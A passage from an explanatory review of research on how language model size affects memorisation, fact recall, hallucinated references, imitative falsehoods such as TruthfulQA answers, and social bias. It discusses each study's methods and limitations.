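The larger models got every calculation in their training data right but failed on all those left out of it. Barron and White argue that the smallest model had too little capacity to memorise the calculations and so had to learn a rule, while the larger ones could rely on memory. The pattern held when they gave all four models the same regularisation, and training the largest for 1.5 million steps instead of 30,000 did not improve its results on the calculations left out.

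None of the models trained on arithmetic and capitals together solved the missing calculations. The smallest got 31% of additions, 39% of subtractions and 2% of capitals right. The next size up recalled 88% of capitals but no longer fitted all the arithmetic. According to the capacity argument, its limited capacity should have pushed it towards learning a rule, but it still failed on the missing calculations.

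Four missing calculations are very little evidence about generalisation. The smallest model also did not learn arithmetic in general, since on new problems with numbers up to 19 it got no additions right and fewer than 5% of subtractions. The researchers also reported the best test score each model reached during training. The test included the missing calculations, so this method favours a model that gets them right only some of the time.

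The task also made memorisation unusually easy, since there were only 200 possible calculations and the models trained on 196 of them thousands of times. With millions of different sums, a lookup table would take far more memory than a rule. Barron and White cite an experiment in which a small transformer trained on binary arithmetic generalised. Barron and White's own results show that extra capacity can favour memorisation when a model trains on a few examples many times, but not that larger language models reason worse. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* found that reasoning improved from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, which suggests the opposite.

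### Familiar phrases that override instructions

The "fonder" example comes from Memo Trap, one of 11 winning tasks in a contest for tests on which larger models do worse. Each of its 936 examples gives a model two endings to choose from, the familiar one and the one the prompt asks for. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) found in *Inverse Scaling* that accuracy fell steadily with scale in most model families. GPT-4 did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model tested.

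McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pre-training when it conflicts with the prompt. Held-out loss would probably not reveal this problem, because "fonder" is almost always the right prediction after "Absence makes the heart grow" in ordinary text. In a related task, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake such as "prios" for "priors", and larger models corrected the mistake more often. The trend was stronger in some model families that developers had trained further on human preferences, even though this training was meant to make them follow instructions.

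Performance does not always keep falling as models grow. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the 11 tasks fell and then rose again in sufficiently large models. With one worked example in the prompt, performance on every task either followed this pattern or stayed flat. On Memo Trap, however, the largest model in Google's PaLM family scored only slightly higher than the next largest and was still below chance.

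The published Memo Trap results discussed here all come from models released in 2023 or earlier. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still cites the 2023 work when explaining inverse scaling. Memo Trap is good evidence that a memorised phrase can override an instruction, but it does not show how often this happens in current models.

### Common facts that displace rare ones

A common fact can also displace a rarer one, as when a model gives the footballer Daniel Reyes's birthday when asked about the chemist of the same name. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) called this knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. When a question contains several conditions, the model may answer as if one of them were missing. For example, when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model named Yoshua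 Bengio, who is Canadian.

To measure the effect of size, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models on artificial statements made of random tokens. Common and rare statements shared most of their text but had different answers, much as "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" to "Day". All the statements counted as true, so bad data could not explain the errors. The researchers calculated a relative hallucination rate:

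relative rate = P(common answer | rare prompt) / P(common answer | common prompt)

A rate of 1 means that the model gives the common answer just as often when the prompt calls for the rare one. The rate rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of each of three quantities:

- how many common statements there were for each rare one, from 2 to 100
- how long the shared text was compared with the words that distinguished the statements
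- how many parameters the model had, from 160 million to 13 billion

The trends also predicted relative rates in models fine-tuned on invented facts, with an average error of 8%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress information more efficiently and so lose rare distinctions. Their mathematical argument covers the number of common statements and the length of the shared text, but not model size. The idea also seems to conflict with Hron and colleagues' finding that larger models recall more of the facts in their training data.

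Part of the difference may come from what the two experiments count. Hron and colleagues counted every wrong answer, but the relative rate counts only cases where the model gives the common answer. Suppose that two models always answer common prompts correctly, and that they give these invented results on rare ones:

| Model | Right answer | Common answer | Other wrong answer | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
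| Smaller | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Larger | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.45 |

The larger model has a higher relative rate but makes far fewer errors overall, so a rising relative rate doesn't show that total hallucinations rise with size.

The amount of data could also matter, because the researchers trained for 40 epochs on the artificial dataset, which had only 11,800 samples. For models with billions of parameters, this is much more repetition relative to unique data than in ordinary pre-training, which favours overfitting. The comparison also mixed several model families, which differ in more than size. The experiment supports the hypothesis that larger models may make more errors from overfitting, but only for facts with close competitors and under heavy repetition.

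Some of these errors occur even though the model has stored the rare fact. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to recover such facts without further training. It removes the neglected word from the prompt, such as "African", and compares the model's predictions with and without it. It then favours answers that the word makes more likely:

score(answer) = log P(answer | full prompt) − log P(answer | prompt without the word)

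This raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat from 41% to 65% on questions about when invented events happened. A model that had never stored the dates could not have improved this much, so Llama-2-7b-chat had been getting many of these questions wrong because a more common answer outweighed the right one.

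## How recall of facts changes with model size and frequency

Models sometimes fail to give facts they have stored, so a test of recall measures access to facts as well as storage. Recall still improves in a fairly regular way with a model's size and with how often the training text mentions a fact.

### Counting the relevant training documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant training documents, meaning those that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents, and over 55% when there were about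 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters.

These counts are rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves, since people who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues then took a sample of questions and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the corpus. They trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on the full corpus and another on what was left. Deleting the documents greatly reduced accuracy on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but made little difference to questions with few, which both models mostly got wrong. This is good evidence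 that frequency itself affects recall.

On questions about rare facts, with fewer than 100 relevant documents, they also found that BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size (R² = 0.98). By extending this line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 10¹⁵. The estimate is of little use for current models because it assumes that the training text stays the same. The largest models of 2022 were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while the K2 Team's largest model was trained on more than 15 trillion.

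The straight line may also be misleading. Li suggests that recall of facts at any one level of obscurity follows an S-curve as models grow, rising slowly, then steeply, before levelling off. The average of several such curves, each centred on a different model size, looks much like a straight line. If BLOOM was still near the bottom of the curve for rare facts, extrapolating the line would underestimate how quickly recall of those facts could improve with model size.

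Language models recall rare facts worst, and giving them relevant documents helps most with those facts. Kandpal and colleagues added three Wikipedia paragraphs, found by keyword search, to each prompt, and accuracy improved most on rare facts. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that retrieves documents from the model's own pre-training data, which also greatly reduced the difficulty with rare facts. The model had already trained on those documents but could not reliably answer from memory.

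### Ten references on each of 24 topics

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. They told the models to return only the list, which gave them no option to abstain.

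An automated service called SourceVerify looked up each reference and checked its title, authors, year, venue and identifier. Correct details raised a reference's score and contradicted ones lowered it. Another language model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. Multiplying the two scores gave a quality score between 0 and 1.

The main analysis covered 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The best fit was

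quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where S is the number of works on the topic and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is an S-curve between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues define P only as the parameter count, but it must be in billions. With raw counts, the formula would give a model with 8 billion parameters a score above 0.999 on every topic. The two models of that size in the analysis averaged 0.32 and 0.05.

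The formula gives these scores:

| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

For a topic with a tenth as many works, a model needs to be about twice as large to get the same score.

The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.599), and size alone accounts for 42 of those 60 percentage points. Much of the unexplained variation probably comes from differences in training. For example, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61, but Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.45. A straight line fits almost as well as the S-curve (R² = 0.566), so the data are only weak evidence for the curve.

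The study is also correlational. Larger models may have had better training data, and the number of works on a topic is only a proxy for how often a model saw any one of them. Each paper on a topic with a million works does not necessarily appear more often, but the topic has more famous papers, and a model has to produce only ten. Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment is better evidence that frequency improves recall. It is also unclear whether the formula applies to facts other than references, which have an unusually regular format and may be unusually common in training text.

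Smith co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it, so the other four researchers ran the comparison with human reviewers and left out Smith's ratings. SourceVerify's ratings matched the reviewers' in 94% of 301 cases. In all 17 disagreements, it failed to confirm a real paper, so the comparison showed no sign that it inflated scores by accepting fabricated papers.

### Signal and interference

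Smith and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory called superposition. A network represents each concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. If there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap, so retrieving one fact also picks up traces of others. Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 1% with 10,000 dimensions and 0.1% with a million.

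Suppose that a fact's signal grows with its frequency f in the training text, as f^b for some constant b. A model can then recall the fact if

f^b > 1/√N

The logarithm of the signal-to-interference ratio is b log f + ½ log N. If N grows as a power of the parameter count P, and f as a power of the number of works on the topic S, this logarithm becomes a weighted sum of log P and log S, as in the fitted formula. The ratio is higher for larger models, which have less interference, and for more common facts, which have a stronger signal.

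The researchers present this as motivation for the formula, not as a derivation. They chose the S-curve because it keeps scores between 0 and 1, and they cannot test the separate assumptions about signal, dimensions and frequency with their data. Other explanations could fit equally well. If models work this way, though, some facts that a model cannot recall would still be present as weak signals.

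### From recycled surnames to real papers

The references look different in each of the S-curve's three regimes. At the bottom of the curve, models fill in templates. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which SourceVerify could verify 22. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Across 236 references, Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for first authors, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

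Models often name a real paper but get some of its details wrong. SourceVerify fully verified 30% of the references from Llama 3.1 8B, 63% from the 70B model and 72% from the 405B model. The share it could not verify at all fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%. The rest were mostly partial matches, some of which may be invented references that happen to resemble a real paper.

The highest scores should level off as models run out of common facts to learn. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.85, so the range of 0.76 to 0.81 for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 is not a ceiling.

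Larger models also recalled papers with fewer citations. Among correctly recalled references, the median citation count was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. This pattern does not depend on comparing topics of different sizes, so it is evidence for the role of frequency that does not rely on the formula.

### An estimate of 50 trillion parameters

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas, the rarest topic. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on that topic too. Their published constants actually give about 33 trillion:

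log₁₀ P = (ln 9 + 5.19 − 0.46 log₁₀ 32) / 1.48 ≈ 4.52

The difference is within the uncertainty of the fit. Lowering the constant, −5.19, by one standard error (0.31) raises the estimate from 33 trillion to 54 trillion.

The choice of scoring method has a larger effect on the required model size. The researchers also fitted the formula to a simpler score, which counts only whether the model gave the title of a real paper. With the constants from that fit, a model needs about 4 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarest topic. Some difference is expected because titles are easier to get right than full references.

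Even 33 trillion parameters is about 80 times the size of the largest model in the fit, and the curve may not keep its shape that far out. The estimate also depends on the training text staying the same. Adding more copies or discussions of those 32 works could raise the score without a larger model.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

In the capacity experiments, researchers trained models on random facts to measure storage in bits. With real models, researchers usually see only right and wrong answers, and a wrong answer might mean that the fact is missing or that the model failed to retrieve it.

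In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the missing detail and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about that detail. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task, without reasoning first.

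To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two asked for the detail, such as where Oasis first played, and two asked the reverse, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model had to get each question right more than half the time. The researchers tested recall with and without step-by-step reasoning, and found these percentages of all facts:

| Model | Stored | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Stored but not recalled |
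|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |

The smallest Gemma model had stored only 14% of the facts it failed to recall without reasoning. The share was 63% for the largest Gemma model and 88% for GPT-5. As models improve, a larger share of these failures comes from failed retrieval rather than missing facts.

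Scaling appears to improve both storage and recall of facts in Calderon and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it mainly improves storage and does not necessarily improve recall. Gemma 3 1B recalled 6% of its stored facts without reasoning, while Gemma 3 27B recalled 47%. Facts that were stored but not recalled became more common only because the larger models stored many more facts.

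The definitions probably exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a model needs to pass only one of two tests for storage but all four for recall. A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each test would appear to have stored 96% of facts but to recall only 41%. The tests aren't independent, so the exaggeration may be smaller. The Wikipedia passage could also help a model guess a detail it never stored, although the researchers tried to exclude details that could be guessed.

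Comparisons within a single type of test avoid some of these problems. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 85% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages but only 63% of those from the least-viewed. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than original ones for any of the 13 models, so models often recognised answers they could not produce.

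The near-complete storage in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro applies to facts on Wikipedia, which developers usually include in training data. These models may not have stored a birthday that appears once in a local newspaper.

### Right answers that a model never gives

Researchers can also look for stored facts in a model's internal activity. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then compared methods of ranking right answers above wrong ones. Some methods used the probability that the model gave to an answer, or to the word "True" when it was asked whether the answer was correct. The last used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity.

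The probe correctly ranked more pairs of right and wrong answers than any other method, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so it varies widely between models of similar size. For about 7% of questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right, but the probe ranked the right answer first when the researchers added it to the list.

One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Gemma never produced the expected answer, "Volvo Buses", but the probe ranked it first.

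This evidence of hidden knowledge is only suggestive, because ranking the right answer above a model's own wrong guesses is easier than finding it among all possible answers, and the probe might partly detect which answers sound plausible. The probe also had limited practical value. Choosing the answer it ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21% to 24%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the right answer had always been among the samples. The experiments included only one model size from each family, so they do not show how hidden knowledge changes with size.

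### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning models write out intermediate text before answering, which helps with recalling facts as well as with arithmetic. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. These figures are for models trained to reason. When the researchers only prompted Gemma models to reason, the models were more likely to produce a right answer at least once but less likely to do so consistently.

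In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, sampling up to 100 answers to each question. Reasoning increased the chance that at least one answer was right, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The gain was no larger on questions that seemed to need several steps, so reasoning probably didn't help mainly by breaking down complex questions.

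They then replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single answer still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one test and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, compared with 27.9% and 56.9% with normal reasoning. A single copy of the phrase helped less, which suggests that the model used the extra tokens for computation even though they were uninformative. On the first test, results got worse when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

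The content of the reasoning also helped. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, for example, the model answered correctly after listing the first nine. The researchers took the related facts that the model had mentioned, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement across repeated samples.

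The model produces these related facts itself, so they may be false. On the first test, 41% of final answers were correct when all the related facts were true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts whose related facts were all true would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, but this requires a way to check the facts.

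Reasoning improved weaker models' scores by a larger percentage, which might mean that these models have more stored knowledge they cannot recall without it. But the study compared only three models, and the same improvement is a larger percentage of a low starting score. The small Gemma models in Calderon and colleagues' study gained little from reasoning.

Reasoning does not always help with facts. In Smith and colleagues' data, turning it on improved the references from Qwen3 8B but worsened those from Qwen3 14B and 32B. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.63, below DeepSeek V3's 0.75. Reasoning may produce fewer useful intermediate facts when a model lists ten obscure papers than when it answers a single question.

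Models may also need training to recall stored facts well. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on factual questions and found that, by default, they did not reason as well as they could. Telling them to think step by step helped, although they did not need this instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved models' recall.

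### Why errors are a poor measure of storage

These results are consistent with the limits on capacity. A model cannot recall a fact it has no information about, so correct answers to unguessable questions give a minimum for how much it has stored. But wrong answers do not show that a model has reached its capacity. A test that counts every error as a missing fact will overestimate underfitting, especially in the strongest models.

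Allen-Zhu and Li's models showed the same gap when each biography had only one wording. Varying the wording made the stored facts easier to recall without adding parameters.

Size still matters for both storage and recall. Without reasoning, Gemma 3 27B gave correct answers for 36% of all the facts. If it had recalled its stored facts at the same rate as the 1-billion-parameter version, it would have done so for about 5%. This comparison may understate how much recall improves with size, because the facts a small model stores are probably among the easiest to recall.

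## When the model faithfully learns errors and biases

The errors described so far would occur even if every statement in the training data were true, an assumption Kalai and colleagues make explicitly. Real training text also contains mistakes, superstitions and lopsided patterns. A model that predicts such text well will reproduce some of these flaws, so a better fit can make its answers less accurate.

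### Telling imitation from underfitting

Suppose 70% of the pages about the actress misprint her birthday as 8 June instead of 8 July. A model that has learned nothing about her gives 8 June a probability of 1/365, or 0.3%, while a model that predicts these pages as well as possible gives it 70%. If the second model always writes its most likely answer, it will be wrong every time. The same improvement in fit would remove the error for the composer, whose birthday nearly every page gives correctly.

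As a model fits its training text better, imitative falsehoods should therefore become more frequent and underfitting errors rarer. An imitative falsehood should also match a falsehood that is common in that text, while there is no particular reason for an underfitting error to match anything people commonly write. Researchers need to check both the trend and the match, because errors in which a common true fact displaces a rarer one can also increase with model size. They can seldom search a commercial model's training data to confirm the match directly, so they usually assume that misconceptions common among people are also common in the text.

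### When the text contains both answers

Training text often contains the truth alongside the falsehood. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested which one small models favour when both are equally common. The training data contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and one wrong one. Krestnikov then measured

correct share = P(correct solution) / [P(correct solution) + P(all possible wrong solutions)]

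A model that only matched the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random, but 48.8% when they came from one false rule applied consistently to every problem of the same type. Smaller models did not favour the truth under this rule either. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was about 5 points above 50% when the errors followed no learnable pattern and 7 points below it when they did.

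Correct solutions follow rules, which might make them easier to learn than random errors but no easier than consistent ones. Krestnikov tested this explanation in two experiments, and neither confirmed it. Models of every size also favoured the truth over one consistent false rule, which affected only the first multiplication in a problem. The experiments still suggest that a model can favour the truth over scattered mistakes without any labels, but often fails to when the mistakes are systematic. Even this advantage may not extend to birthdays, because neither 8 June nor 8 July follows from a rule. The number of pages with each date probably matters most.

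### The 2021 TruthfulQA result

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the best-known test of imitative falsehoods. The test has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, answered only "You smash a mirror." The largest, with 175 billion, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

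An answer counted as truthful if it made no false statement, so "I have no comment" was truthful. The best result came from the largest GPT-3, prompted to avoid common myths and to decline to answer unless it was certain. It answered 58% of questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who had internet access and about two minutes per question. Only 21% of the model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

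With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, larger models were less truthful:

| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | Both | True share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, hardly changes. False answers rose from 63% to 80% of the total mainly because larger models gave fewer uninformative answers like "You smash a mirror." Their informative answers were false about as often as those of smaller models.

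Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, in which a model cannot avoid the question. They scored each model by how much probability it gave to the true answers relative to the false ones. Larger models still did worse. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the model with 6 billion parameters scored 12% lower than the one with 125 million. So smaller models' tendency to say less doesn't fully explain why they were more truthful.

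Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to remove the misconception, which let them check whether the models were imitating misconceptions or just failing because of odd wording. The largest GPT-3 wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly answered that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Larger models did better on these edited questions. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning had little effect on the scores. Both results suggest that imitation caused many of the errors.

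### Objections to the test

Lin and colleagues tested questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, leaving 437. This selection makes that model look worse than the others. They wrote the other 380 questions without testing them on it first, although they drew on what they had learned from the earlier ones.

On the untested questions, average truthfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.26 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, then rose slightly to 0.28 for the largest. The selection of questions therefore seems to explain the last part of the decline but not the rest. Scores on these questions also fell in the GPT-Neo/J family, from 0.38 to 0.29, although that family was not used to choose the questions.

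The multiple-choice version had a different flaw, which was that its true and false answers differed in form. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could use these differences to reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question. A model's score could therefore reflect skill at spotting the odd one out. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that offers only two answers, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Models' scores on the old and new versions correlated very highly, which suggests that most models had not relied much on such tricks.

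The two-answer version still contains clues to which answer is true. *Judging by the Cover* reports that six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and number of negations, help separate true answers from false ones without using the question. Small differences in multiple-choice scores are therefore weak evidence about truthfulness.

### What later training and larger models changed

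The trend began to reverse soon after the test appeared. Lin and colleagues added results for newer models to their paper, and in three families the largest models scored higher than smaller ones on the multiple-choice version. The first was InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human preferences. The second was an Anthropic model trained to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, Anthropic's model still got worse with size. The third was Google DeepMind's Gopher, which was pre-trained on data filtered more heavily for high-quality scientific sources.

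Improvement was slow at first. Lin and colleagues extended a straight line through the scores of three InstructGPT models and estimated that even a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, compared with 95% for people. They expected real progress to be faster, and it was. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* describes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as probably close to human performance on the two-answer version, although nobody had measured how people score on it.

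Truthfulness also improves with size in many models that have had only pre-training, so preference training is not the only cause. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared TruthfulQA scores for 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, scores fell with size among small models, then rose beyond a certain size. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in OPT to 7 billion in Falcon. In Pythia it was about 3.5 billion, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 13.4 billion.

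Two families trained on carefully selected data, Phi and Qwen3, showed no decline at any size tested. Amin attributes this to the data, but other parts of training also changed between Qwen generations. Many families contained only a few models, so the exact turning points are uncertain. The test questions have been public since 2021, so newer training data may include them.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports similar results. TruthfulQA accuracy rose with size in every model family tested, and models with under a billion parameters scored below chance. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% right, while guessing would give about 26%. The models' median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% at every size, so the smallest models were typically confident even though most of their answers were wrong.

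Larger models do not seem to be harder to correct either. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters until their rate of false answers fell below a fixed target. The computation required was proportional to N^−0.05, where N is the number of parameters, so it fell only slightly as model size increased. The advantage of larger models shrank considerably when Canale set each model's target relative to its starting error rate. The tests offered only two answers, so they do not show how well the correction carries over to free writing.

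The 2021 trend now holds mainly in small base models. Its reversal is evidence against the simplest form of the wrong-data hypothesis, that a model that reproduces its training text more closely must produce more falsehoods. Text about a popular misconception often includes corrections, and a model that has learned both can repeat either the misconception or the correction. Even in 2021, the prompt that warned against myths raised the proportion of true answers among the largest GPT-3's informative answers from 19% to 34%. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) likewise found that models accepted popular psychological myths less often than people did.

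Most TruthfulQA questions concern famous misconceptions, so good scores do not show that a model would pick the actress's true birthday when most pages have it wrong and nobody has corrected the error in print. Progress during training can also be uneven. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that Mercury's day is longer than its year. As pre-training continued, models switched back and forth between tracking what was true and what sounded true.

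### How an association becomes an answer about a person

A model can also learn a bias from text in which every statement is true. Suppose 80% of the engineers mentioned in the training data are men. A well-fitted model choosing a pronoun for an unknown engineer gives "he" a probability of about 80%. If it always picks the most likely word, it writes "he" every time. It thus turns a tendency across a group into a default answer about an individual it has no information about.

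A definite answer is an error when the information given doesn't settle the question. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) gives the example of a man and a woman at an engineering event. If nothing indicates which of them is the engineer, the right answer is "unknown". If the text identifies the woman as the engineer, both "the man" and "unknown" are wrong. A larger model should read the second text more accurately, but it may also have learned the stereotype that engineers are men more precisely, so the effect of size is hard to predict.

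Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, found evidence of both effects in three families of older models, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5, with up to 3 billion parameters. In one test, RoBERTa and T5 models filled in the missing word in sentences such as "[blank] worked as an engineer", and larger models favoured the stereotypical pronoun more strongly. In another test, models had to work out whether "she" or "he" in a sentence about an engineer and a client referred to the engineer. Larger models made fewer mistakes, and changing the pronoun's gender changed their answers less often.

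However, the share of the remaining mistakes that followed the stereotype rose between the smallest model and the largest, from 17% to 41% in DeBERTa, from 11% to 21% in RoBERTa and from 9% to 16% in T5. The number of stereotyped mistakes can fall even as their share rises. If a small model makes 100 mistakes and 17% follow the stereotype, that is 17 stereotyped mistakes, while a larger model that makes 30 mistakes with a 41% share makes only about 12.

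### Social bias in newer models

Paxton and colleagues tested newer models on BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions about age, gender, race, religion and other attributes. Accuracy rose with model size in every family, but bias showed no simple trend. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 49% at 0.6 billion parameters to 89% at 8 billion, and Gemma 3's rose from 39% at 1 billion to 92% at 12 billion.

A model can appear less biased by answering fewer questions. Paxton and colleagues also made 50 lower-precision versions of the models, and 26 of these gave fewer biased answers than the originals. Of those 26, 20 also answered "unknown" more often than the originals did when the text contained the answer. In one question, the text described a truck driver with an exclusive credit card and another who paid with food assistance. The original model attributed the exclusive card to the wrong driver, in line with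 a racial stereotype, while the lower-precision version answered that this couldn't be determined.

Answering "unknown" had hidden two opposite tendencies in larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. When the researchers removed that option from questions where models had chosen it, these larger models tended to go against the stereotype more often when the question was negative and to follow it more often when it was not.

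Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, found a similar split between the statements models agree with and the associations they make. They measured explicit bias by asking models whether they agreed with stereotyped statements, and implicit bias by having them fill the gaps in sentences such as "[blank] is good as [blank] is bad" from a mixed list of names associated with Black and White people. Across Llama base models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, explicit bias fell and implicit bias rose with size. The largest model agreed with stereotyped statements in 3% of tests but made the stereotyped pairing in about 72%.

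The test's design may explain part of the increase in implicit bias. A model choosing two of the ten names at random would make the stereotyped pairing about 28% of the time, so a small model that did not understand the task would look fairly unbiased. The larger models in this comparison also often had more training data. Preference training almost eliminated explicit bias in the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models but left their implicit bias roughly unchanged.

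Whether bias rises with model size depends on the test. Across ten models, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found a correlation of 0.82 between size and gender bias on one benchmark when the test compared groups directly, but only 0.02 when it presented each group in isolation. Asking whether larger models are more biased therefore makes little sense without specifying the task and whether the model can abstain.

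### Unequal accuracy across countries and languages

A model may answer questions about France more accurately than questions about Chad, or do better in English than in Hausa. Users could reasonably call this a bias, though its main cause is probably sparse data. Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment showed that a model's recall of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training data. If 500 training documents give a French mayor's birthday and only two give a Chadian mayor's, the model is more likely to get the French mayor's right.

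The test for imitation separates the two cases. A wrong birthday for the Chadian mayor usually matches no popular falsehood, and accuracy should improve with more documents about Chad or a model that retains rare facts better. Some errors about poorly covered countries are still imitative, because a misconception has more influence on a model when few documents contradict it.

### How many false documents change an answer

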